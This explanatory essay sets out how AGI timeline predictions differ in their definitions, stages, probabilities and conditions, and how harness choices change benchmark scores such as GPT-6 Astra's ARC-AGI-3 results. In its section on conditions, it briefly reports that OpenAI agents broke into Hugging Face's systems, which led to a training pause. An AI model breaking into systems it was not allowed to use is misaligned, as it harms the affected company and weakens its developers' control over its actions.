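# AGI timeline predictions: what "AI" and "AGI" refer to in them, how the dates are produced, and how to check them

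## What an AGI timeline prediction contains

An AGI timeline prediction is a claim about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. AGI means roughly a computer system as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does one job. Company executives, investors, survey panels and forecasting groups all publish such predictions. In autumn 2026, their predictions ranged from "already here" to the middle of the century.

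Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, is at the early end of the range. He told reporters "I think we're there" when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), part of a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list with "AGI 2027." Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* puts that at 2028 or 2029. The latest date, 2050, comes from a panel of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on these forecasts.

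| Forecaster | Date | Definition of AGI used |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Already here | None given; he left the judgment to his audience |
| State of AI Report 2026 | 2027 | None given |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2028 or 2029 | A system with the full cognitive range of the human brain |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Better than a top-10% professional at non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost |

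Lee warns against measuring a disagreement between forecasters by subtracting one date from another, because they are not forecasting the same thing. Their predictions can differ in five components: which systems count; what level they must reach; whether the event is the existence of such a system, its use, or its economic effect; the date and its probability; and the conditions under which the forecast holds.

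Here is an invented prediction with all five components: "There is a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, some company will have built a language model that can do any remote office job as well as a typical professional, using ordinary software tools and no human help, provided that no government stops the training of larger models." A reader in 2033 could check whether this had happened. "AGI 2027" gives only a date, so readers have to guess the other four components.

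### Which systems count

The systems behind the recent claims each consist of a language model and a harness. A language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from many adjustable numbers, called weights) that a developer trains to predict text and usually trains further to follow instructions and solve problems. On its own, the model takes in text and produces text. To book a flight or repair a program, it needs the harness, which is the surrounding software that gives it tools, a memory and repeated turns at the task.

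The harness can greatly affect how capable a model appears. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a controlled study of GLM-5.1, a Chinese language model, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. Changing the tools, context and feedback, but not the model's weights, raised its success rate from 52.5% to 65.5%. Forecasters with different harnesses in mind may therefore disagree about how capable AI already is.

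Whether a system counts as AGI can also depend on how much human help it needs. A system that can finish a week's work if an engineer corrects it every few hours is useful, but it would not meet a definition that requires machines to work unaided.

### What level they must reach

The word "general" in AGI refers to breadth. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain, reason with general knowledge and take over industrial or military work that otherwise needs human intelligence. Few people noticed his use of it. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the same phrase to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a book title that would distinguish work on general intelligence from the narrow AI of the time, and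 their circle made it common. Goertzel writes in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (2026) that he "first coined the term" twenty years ago, but Gubrud's use is older.

These researchers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Goertzel tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that "the human level is an arbitrary point." Musser distinguishes a system's breadth, meaning the range of tasks it can attempt, from how well it does them. The current use of "AGI" conflates the two. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, while the first large language models could attempt a wide range but didn't do them very well.

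The choice between these dimensions can move a date by years, even when people agree about the technology. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, emphasizes breadth and argues that AGI arrived with language models, a case he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University made in a 2023 essay. He tells Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence. Someone who uses the word that way could agree with him on every fact about current models and still put AGI well in the future.

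Even a technical term may not specify a single level of capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses "high-level machine intelligence", a term from surveys of AI researchers, for two different thresholds. In one place it means machines that outperform humans at every task. In another it means machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the RAND researchers checked and revised it.) A reader who sees a date for "high-level machine intelligence" still has to look up the wording of the question behind it.

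### Existence, deployment or economic effect

Suppose that two forecasters agree on the systems and on the level. They may still be dating different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages:

- **Capability:** an AI system with the given ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Deployment:** widely used products or workflows include that ability, but broad effects on society have not yet appeared.
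- **Societal transformation:** the ability begins to have measurable effects, at significant scale, on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

Computer scientists usually forecast capability, and economists usually forecast transformation. In the RAND example, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right if a large change in the labour market comes about fifteen years after the first capable system.

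Sarma and colleagues offer evidence both for and against such a delay. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, so a fifteen-year delay would be short by that standard. However, software spreads faster than electric motors. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. I would not rely heavily on either comparison, since using a chatbot is very different from reorganising a firm around one.

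The gap between capability and deployment can also be deliberate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and kept its strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). For someone concerned with dangerous abilities, the relevant date is when the system first exists. A ministry planning school courses or unemployment insurance can watch for economic effects, which leave more time to respond. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and the lead time they thought they had.

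Two dates can be far apart and still belong to the same stage. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for "full automation of labor". The question about full automation asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers, and told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Both dates therefore concern capability, although Sarma and colleagues explain the later one partly by economic deployment. Much of the 69-year difference must come from how people respond to the two wordings.

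### The date and its probability

A forecaster who is unsure of the date has a probability distribution, which assigns chances to the possible dates. The easiest way to write it down is to give the chance that the event happens by the end of each of several years. The figures below are invented.

| AGI by the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4% | 25% | 50% |
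| 2030 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 2035 | 30% | 75% | 97% |
| 2040 | 50% | 85% | 98% |

Three people, A, B and C, could all say "AGI by 2030" in good faith and mean different things. A means there is a 10% chance, which is high enough to prepare for. B means it is as likely as not, and C would be surprised if it didn't happen. If 2031 arrives without AGI, that will count heavily against C's prediction but only slightly against A's.

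The usual summary of a distribution is its median date, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. Here the medians are 2040 for A, 2030 for B and 2028 for C. B gives a 50% chance that AGI will come after 2030 and a 25% chance that it will come after 2035, so the median is not a deadline. The columns do not have to reach 100%, because a forecaster may see some chance that AGI will never arrive. Someone who gives "never" more than a 50% chance has no median date.

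The median date reported for a panel of experts is often a median of medians. Each expert gives the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, and the organisers report the middle answer. That date doesn't show how unsure each expert is or how much the experts disagree. The median can be 2050 whether every expert says 2050 or their answers run from 2030 to 2100.

Public statements seldom include the percentage. Hassabis gave one in an earlier interview, The Big Interview's *Demis Hassabis on the Future of Work in the Age of AI*, where he said there was "maybe 50% chance" of AGI in the next five to ten years. This is still ambiguous because the 50% could apply to the fifth year or the tenth. His newer estimate of "two to three years" is shorter but has no percentage, so it is unclear how much of the change is in the date and how much is in his confidence.

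### The conditions

A conditional forecast holds only if a stated condition is met. The institute's 2050 is one. According to Lee, its experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI had been reached, and 2050 is their median date on the assumption that this happens. The chance of AGI by 2050 without that assumption is lower:

P(by 2050) = P(by 2100) × P(by 2050, given by 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

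So the headline date corresponds to a chance of about 40%. The unconditional median is the date at which the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 / 0.80), which is after 2050. This calculation is approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Still, leaving out the condition makes the panel sound more confident of an early date than it was.

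Predictions also rest on background assumptions. Sarma and colleagues say their analysis largely assumes continued investment, scaling and improvement, and they list what could disrupt these: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation. Such a disruption was a realistic possibility in 2026. Benaich describes how OpenAI paused some of its training work after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He also describes calls for slower gains in capability from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and from employees of leading laboratories. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2029 may have included the chance of a slowdown in the estimate, or may mean 2029 if nobody slows down. The same forecaster should give an earlier date when assuming no slowdown, and if a slowdown did happen, it would leave that forecast untested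 rather than prove it wrong.

The condition may be the most useful component for decision-makers. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters for dates under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, so that officials can compare the likely results of their options.

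## Deciding which systems the word "AI" refers to

People use the word "AI" for things as different as an academic discipline and a spam filter. The word can have at least five meanings in a prediction such as this invented one: "AI will diagnose patients better than doctors by 2035."

| Meaning of "AI" | What the prediction then claims |
|---|---|
| A research field | Work in the field will lead to better diagnosis, by some route |
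| Any product that uses machine learning | Separate products, such as one for X-rays and one for skin cancer, will each beat specialists |
| A language model | One model will do it from a written description of the patient |
| A language model with its harness | The model will do it with access to records, test results and medical databases |
| A future system built by any method | Some machine will do it, perhaps one that works quite unlike today's |

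The more systems the word "AI" covers, the higher the forecast probability should be. Suppose a forecaster gives language models with harnesses a 20% chance of reaching AGI by 2035 and gives another method a 15% chance. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.80 × 0.85) = 32%. The forecaster could report the chance that "AI" reaches AGI by 2035 as 20% if the word covers only language models with harnesses, or 32% if it covers both methods.

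### The dispute over the word

The computer scientist John McCarthy used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He later admitted he chose it partly to avoid association with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and with its leading figure, Norbert Wiener. According to Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other founders of the field, thought "complex information processing" was a better name. That name, which involves no comparison with people, referred to behaviour such as learning, problem solving and pattern recognition. They thought this behaviour came from many simple processes, none of them central.

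The term "artificial intelligence" invites a comparison between humans and machines, and researchers have repeatedly changed where they draw the line between the two. Musser describes how they moved it after programs won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared. Alexa Steinbrueck (2026), in *Talking about 'AI'*, recalls hearing that "AI is always what hasn't been achieved yet." If a task stops counting as AI once a machine can do it, a prediction that AI will soon do that task can never come true.

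What people call "AI" has also changed with fashion. Before the success of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), even many machine-learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed the statistical rigour of their work, according to a panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Many companies now put the label on everything they can, including, as Steinbrueck points out, calendar tools that only follow fixed rules. Any rise in the number of "AI products" is therefore partly due to relabelling.

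Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known complaint about the word "AI" in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. They imagine a world in which "vehicle" is the only word for any means of transport. People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks used the same comparison in his chapter of the AAAI report, which is quoted in Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* He writes that almost anything one says about "vehicles" is true of only a small fraction of them, and that hype grows when people apply a claim about one kind to all the others.

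In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) argued that writers should keep using the word "AI" because readers already know it, academics have used it since the 1950s, and "large language model" needs an explanation every time. He accepted that the word makes people think of science fiction, but instead of dropping it, he suggested telling them that ChatGPT is "not AGI". (Two days later he called the post clumsily written and published a replacement.) He didn't think the accuracy of "ChatGPT isn't AGI" was up for debate, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already disputed it in print, and by September 2026 the president of OpenAI was disputing it too.

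By contrast, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, regard "AI" as a marketing term that doesn't pick out any coherent set of technologies. They recommend talking about automation instead and asking what exactly a company is automating. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni similarly argue, in a 2026 paper quoted on Language Log, that developers give words like "agent" a narrow technical definition, benefit from the much richer everyday meaning, and retreat to the technical definition when someone objects.

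Bender and Hanna's question is worth asking of any forecast. Replacing "AI" with "automation", as they suggest, wouldn't fix the problem, because "automation" is even broader and includes washing machines. Forecasters can keep using "AI" if they say which systems they mean.

### Two definitions in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives separate legal definitions for systems and models. An "AI system" is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This covers both ChatGPT and a bank's software for scoring loan applicants. A "general-purpose AI model" displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. According to the Act's explanatory notes, a model needs other components,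 such as a user interface, to become part of a system.

The first definition is about what a product does, and the second is about how many things a model can do. Neither requires human-level skill, so a company can sell a general-purpose AI model without claiming to have built AGI.

A forecaster can borrow the Act's distinction between model and system, but should be careful with its other definitions. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A forecast of when AGI will first exist would have to include those models.

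### How a language model becomes a general-purpose system

Training starts with text prediction. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

The loss is 0.36 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.7, and 2.3 if it gave only 0.1. The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens. Grammar and knowledge of the subject both help the model predict the next word. For example, some representation of how bills work helps it continue "The shop charged the tax twice, so the total was too".

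At this point the model only continues text. Given a customer's complaint about a bill, it might write a second complaint, because complaints often appear together on web pages. So developers train it further on examples of instructions followed by good answers, and on judgments about which of two answers is better. After this training, the model usually replies to the complaint.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training program rewards success. Training raises the probability of the kinds of steps that appear in successful attempts. It works best where software can check the result, such as a math problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. Models trained this way often write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's models write private reasoning messages before they reply or use a tool, according to OpenAI's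 *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

To do anything beyond writing, the model uses the tools in its harness. It writes a request in a fixed format, for example to open the file that calculates the shop's bills. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model receives next. By repeating these steps, the system can find the line that adds the tax twice, change it, run the tests and try again if they fail.

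Long jobs also need memory. The weights normally stay the same while the model works, so anything it needs from earlier in the job has to be in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. When the window fills up, a simple harness deletes the oldest messages. Other harnesses replace the older messages with a summary, which is called compaction, or save notes that the model can read later.

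With all of this in place, the same weights can answer the complaint, repair the billing program and plan a holiday if the instructions and tools are changed. This makes the system general-purpose, meaning that people can use it for many kinds of task without anyone building it separately for each one. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is narrow by comparison, though extremely good at its one job.

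General-purpose systems are taking over some of the work of narrow ones. *The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025) describes customer-service chatbots that now sort requests and look up information, tasks that used to require separate models. It also notes that most systems for autonomous driving and medical imaging still use specialised models. Progress in language models is therefore weak evidence about when cars will drive themselves everywhere.

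### Whether these systems are general

A system can be broad without being good at everything. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that AGI would still be "jagged", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected it to manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, but not all of them equally well. Much of the disagreement over whether today's systems are general is about whether breadth is enough or whether some missing ability rules them out.

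Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think breadth is enough for a system to count as AGI. In their 2023 essay they pointed out that language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities, because predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world. One objection is that language and reasoning are separate in humans, since people who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate the two so cleanly, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do badly.

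A commentary in *Nature* in early 2026 reached the same conclusion by requiring no more of machines than we do of people. Its criteria were breadth across several domains and strong performance within them, and it argued that language models met both. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls this circular because developers build the models to produce the signs of intelligence used to test them. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that good results on well-known tests don't establish flexibility in new situations. Their objection is easier to check than Salvaggio's, because one can test the systems in new situations.

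ARC-AGI-3 attempts to do that with a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level. ARC Prize also points out that its games, unlike much of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

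This result bears on several of the abilities that critics say are missing.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should be much more compact than a human, have read far less, and still learn and reason better. Astra now learns a new game from less experience than most people need, which answers part of his complaint, but it first had to train on far more text than anyone could read. A reader can reasonably disagree with Bach only by leaving that training out of the comparison.

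Il Giornale's *Tutti aspettano l'AGI, ma nessuno sa davvero cos'è* reports that Goertzel wants a system that can enter new domains, find new solutions and carry knowledge from one field to another. After using Astra, he says it lacks a creative spark and only does things he could do himself, though it does them faster. OpenAI credits an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. If that is right, a model has done something mathematicians had not, though Goertzel may still be right about his own work with Astra.

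Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, objects to the word "general". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, he and researchers from Columbia University, New York University and the company Distyl argue that evolution specialised human intelligence for a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that we feel general because we can't see our blind spots. Hassabis had answered similar arguments earlier, saying that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence and that brains are extremely general. Both can be right, since LeCun measures human intelligence against every possible problem and Hassabis measures it against the problems people care about.

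LeCun also makes the technical objection that errors in language models "diverge exponentially with prediction length." The simplest version of this argument assumes that each step has the same small probability e of going wrong and that nothing corrects the mistakes. The chance of completing n steps without an error is then (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that is 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500. But a harness can show the model a failed test or an unexpected screen, and the model can then try something else. The formula therefore overstates the problem wherever the system can notice its mistakes, though compounding errors remain a serious worry for work where mistakes stay hidden for a long time.

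As for particular abilities, il Giornale reports that LeCun finds current systems very weak in three:

- **Planning.** In ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote down ordered sequences of moves and carried them out. That is real planning, but in small worlds where the same action always has the same effect.
- **Persistent memory.** Harnesses supply this with saved notes and summaries. The model can look up what happened last week, but the experience doesn't change its weights, so it is closer to keeping a diary than to acquiring a skill.
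- **Understanding of the physical world.** Here 2026 systems have the least to show. The published results for Astra that AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists are mostly for mathematics, computer use, software and abstract games, none of which involves handling objects.

A forecaster whose definition of AGI requires physical skill should therefore expect AGI later than one whose definition requires only computer work. Whether memory in a harness counts as memory is a matter of definition, and forecasters should settle it before they argue about dates.

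### What 76% of researchers doubted

Articles about AGI often cite a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that current methods would produce it. The figure comes from the AAAI panel report, which the association's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, announced at its 2025 conference (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). The panel of 24 researchers worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and collected 475 responses from the wider community. Of the respondents, 67% were academics and 53% were in North America (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*).

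According to Frank Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, the question was whether "scaling up" current AI approaches could lead to AGI. The 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely." Scaling up means using more data, larger models and more computing power. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with "large language models", which changes the claim. A researcher could doubt that scaling alone will be enough and still expect a language model to reach AGI with better training, tools and memory.

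The survey also did not ask when AGI would arrive, so the 76% would include someone who expected a new method to succeed by 2030. More than 60% of respondents thought that a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, working partly with explicit rules and logic. It is unclear whether a language model that writes and runs its own programs meets that condition.

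The 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which themes to answer, and only 31% of them, about 147 people, answered the questions on robots and other physical systems. AAAI warns that those respondents selected themselves. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, 76% would be roughly 110 people. The result is good evidence that many academics in early 2025 doubted that scale alone would be enough for AGI, but they had not seen the systems of late 2026, so it is poor evidence about those.

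### Which score did "the AI" get?

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve private reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. The headline scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

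ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much working the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows, so they don't isolate the effect of the harness. Changing the harness adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Astra scores higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

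These percentages measure how efficiently a player uses actions compared with a human baseline, not just the share of games completed. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The scores in the table come from a separate, less exposed set, so the comparison is rough, but 62.7% is probably not a poor result by human standards.

News coverage often mixed scores from the two harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% without naming the harness in the same sentence. Many outlets then compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch story did this. On the Standard harness, the change of model raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. Changing the harness, with the same model and effort, raised it further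 to 98.6%.

If "the AI" means a system, both scores count as scores for "the AI", because ARC Prize tested two systems that share a model. Neither score measures the model alone, because the model couldn't play the games without some harness to pass on its moves.

Which figure to use depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The 99.9% figure is the relevant one if the question is whether any existing system can solve the games. TNW objects that an assembled system earned that score, while the product on sale is a model. That is true for a programmer who buys access to the model and doesn't use the extra features. But OpenAI says it uses both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so many customers get something closer to the assembled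 system.

Harnesses can matter just as much for other companies' models. Strands Agents, a harness developer, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* to have raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. The developer has an interest in that result, which needs independent confirmation. A good harness also doesn't make every model equally capable. The same two features that helped Astra had a smaller effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games in OpenAI's own test.

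If someone had predicted in January 2026, "AI will score 95% on ARC-AGI-3 by October," the prediction would have come true the day Astra launched, provided any harness was allowed. But with the Standard harness, Astra scored more than 30 points below that target.

### A rule for naming the system

A forecast should describe the system well enough that a stranger who sees a new result can tell whether it counts. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does this for test scores by labelling each entry with the type of system and the harness. A forecast about AGI needs a few more details:

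1. The method: language models only, or anything that works.
2. The harness: which tools and memory it may include, and whether its developers may design it for the particular test.
3. The help and money allowed: whether people may step in after the first instruction, and how much the system may spend.
4. Whether one system must do everything.

The word "AI" can also refer to several systems taken together. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. AGI Society points out that an ability that several systems show together is not necessarily an ability of Astra. Combining the best results from every laboratory's models would describe a system that nobody has built.

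A forecaster can define "AI" in one sentence, such as "By 'AI' I mean a single system, built by any method, with any general-purpose tools and memory but no software written for the test, working without human help after the first instruction and costing no more than a human expert." If a published forecast says only "AI", readers can work out its date under the widest and narrowest plausible meanings. If the two dates are years apart, the headline date is of little use until the forecaster says which systems they meant.

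## Choosing a definition of AGI and applying it to a current model

Forecasters who agree on which systems count as AI still have to say what such a system must do to count as AGI. Definitions differ on whether the test is the work a system can do, its results on tests of mental ability, how quickly it learns, or whether it could survive without people. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares three well-known definitions and argues that they measure three separate quantities, so they can't be rival estimates of the same one. A system can therefore meet one definition and fail another, as GPT-6 Astra does.

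### Doing most paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Employers and governments can easily relate this definition to their own plans, but it is hard to measure whether a system meets it.

The charter doesn't specify whether "most" work is measured by hours or by wages. Suppose desk work makes up 40% of a country's working hours and earns 55% of its wages. A system that beat people at all desk work, and at nothing else, would beat them at most work measured by wages but less than half measured by hours. The charter also doesn't specify whether to compare the system with an average worker or a very good one. Aguilera Briones adds that it leaves open how much supervision the system may have, how much it may cost and how long it may take.

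The list of valuable work also changes. Once a machine does a job for almost nothing, people stop paying much for it, so the work that still pays well is increasingly the work that machines can't do. One threshold from forecasting and risk research avoids this by fixing the list in advance. According to Aguilera Briones, it requires that machines be able to fill more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not employers use the machines.

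People already disagree about whether a model has met the charter's definition. The writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, more or less had. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, rejected this in January 2026 because the model could not yet do some useful things people do, such as run a vending machine profitably. That objection is good under Wikipedia's definition, which requires a system to match people at "virtually all cognitive tasks," but weaker under the charter's, because a system could fail at running vending machines and still outperform people at most work.

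### Matching a well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." They don't include economic value in the definition, pointing out that narrow products such as the iPhone can make a great deal of money. The 33 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

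Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their test from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the theory from a century of test results by looking at which tests the same people tend to do well on. The AGI test covers ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
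| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain consists of smaller tests. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 4 points for induction (working out a hidden rule), 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people know, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction. It also lost the point for adaptation, which comes from a card-sorting test where the player learns only whether each move was right or wrong.

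The total rose by 30 points in two and a half years, but very unevenly. Mathematics, reasoning and hearing account for 19 of those points, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so further gains have to come from other domains. A forecaster who extends the line from 27% through 57% to 100% is assuming that the domains that did not improve will start to.

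Memory storage is the clearest example. The tests check whether a system can recall an address from earlier in the day, the ending of a story from yesterday or a user's standing preferences. Both models scored zero. Because the total is a sum, a zero lowers it by only 10 points, however badly it limits the system in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

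The equal weights are a choice too. In the other nine domains, GPT-5 earned 57 of the 90 available points, or 63%. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other domains shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would score 44%:

total = (0.30 × 0) + (0.70 × 63%) = 44%

Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores together, which suits a theory in which strengths make up for weaknesses. Multiplying the scores would give zero, and would suit a theory in which every ability is indispensable. Their comparison of intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest part fits multiplication better.

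The paper gives no score for any 2026 model. Anyone can produce one by grading the test's list of tasks by hand, but two graders may disagree. Tests designed for humans can also mislead when a machine takes them. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unspoken cues from people. Conversely, a capable test taker can do badly because the format is unfamiliar.

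### Outperforming a given share of people

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, has no single finishing line. It treats breadth and performance as separate dimensions. A general system is one that handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its level then depends on how it compares with people at most of those tasks:

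| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals as "Emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones notes that the paper treats the next level, "Competent AGI", as the closest match to what most people had meant by AGI. The paper therefore applies the label "AGI" to these chatbots without classing them as AGI in the usual sense.

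*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), a paper by DeepMind researchers, proposes a more detailed method. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine the basic faculties. Evaluators would test a system on each faculty with private tasks, give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions, and plot the share of people that the system outperforms.

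The result depends heavily on which people the model is compared with. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, whereas "Levels of AGI" uses adults who have the relevant skill. In translation from Japanese, the median adult outside Japan scores close to zero, while the median skilled adult is a working translator.

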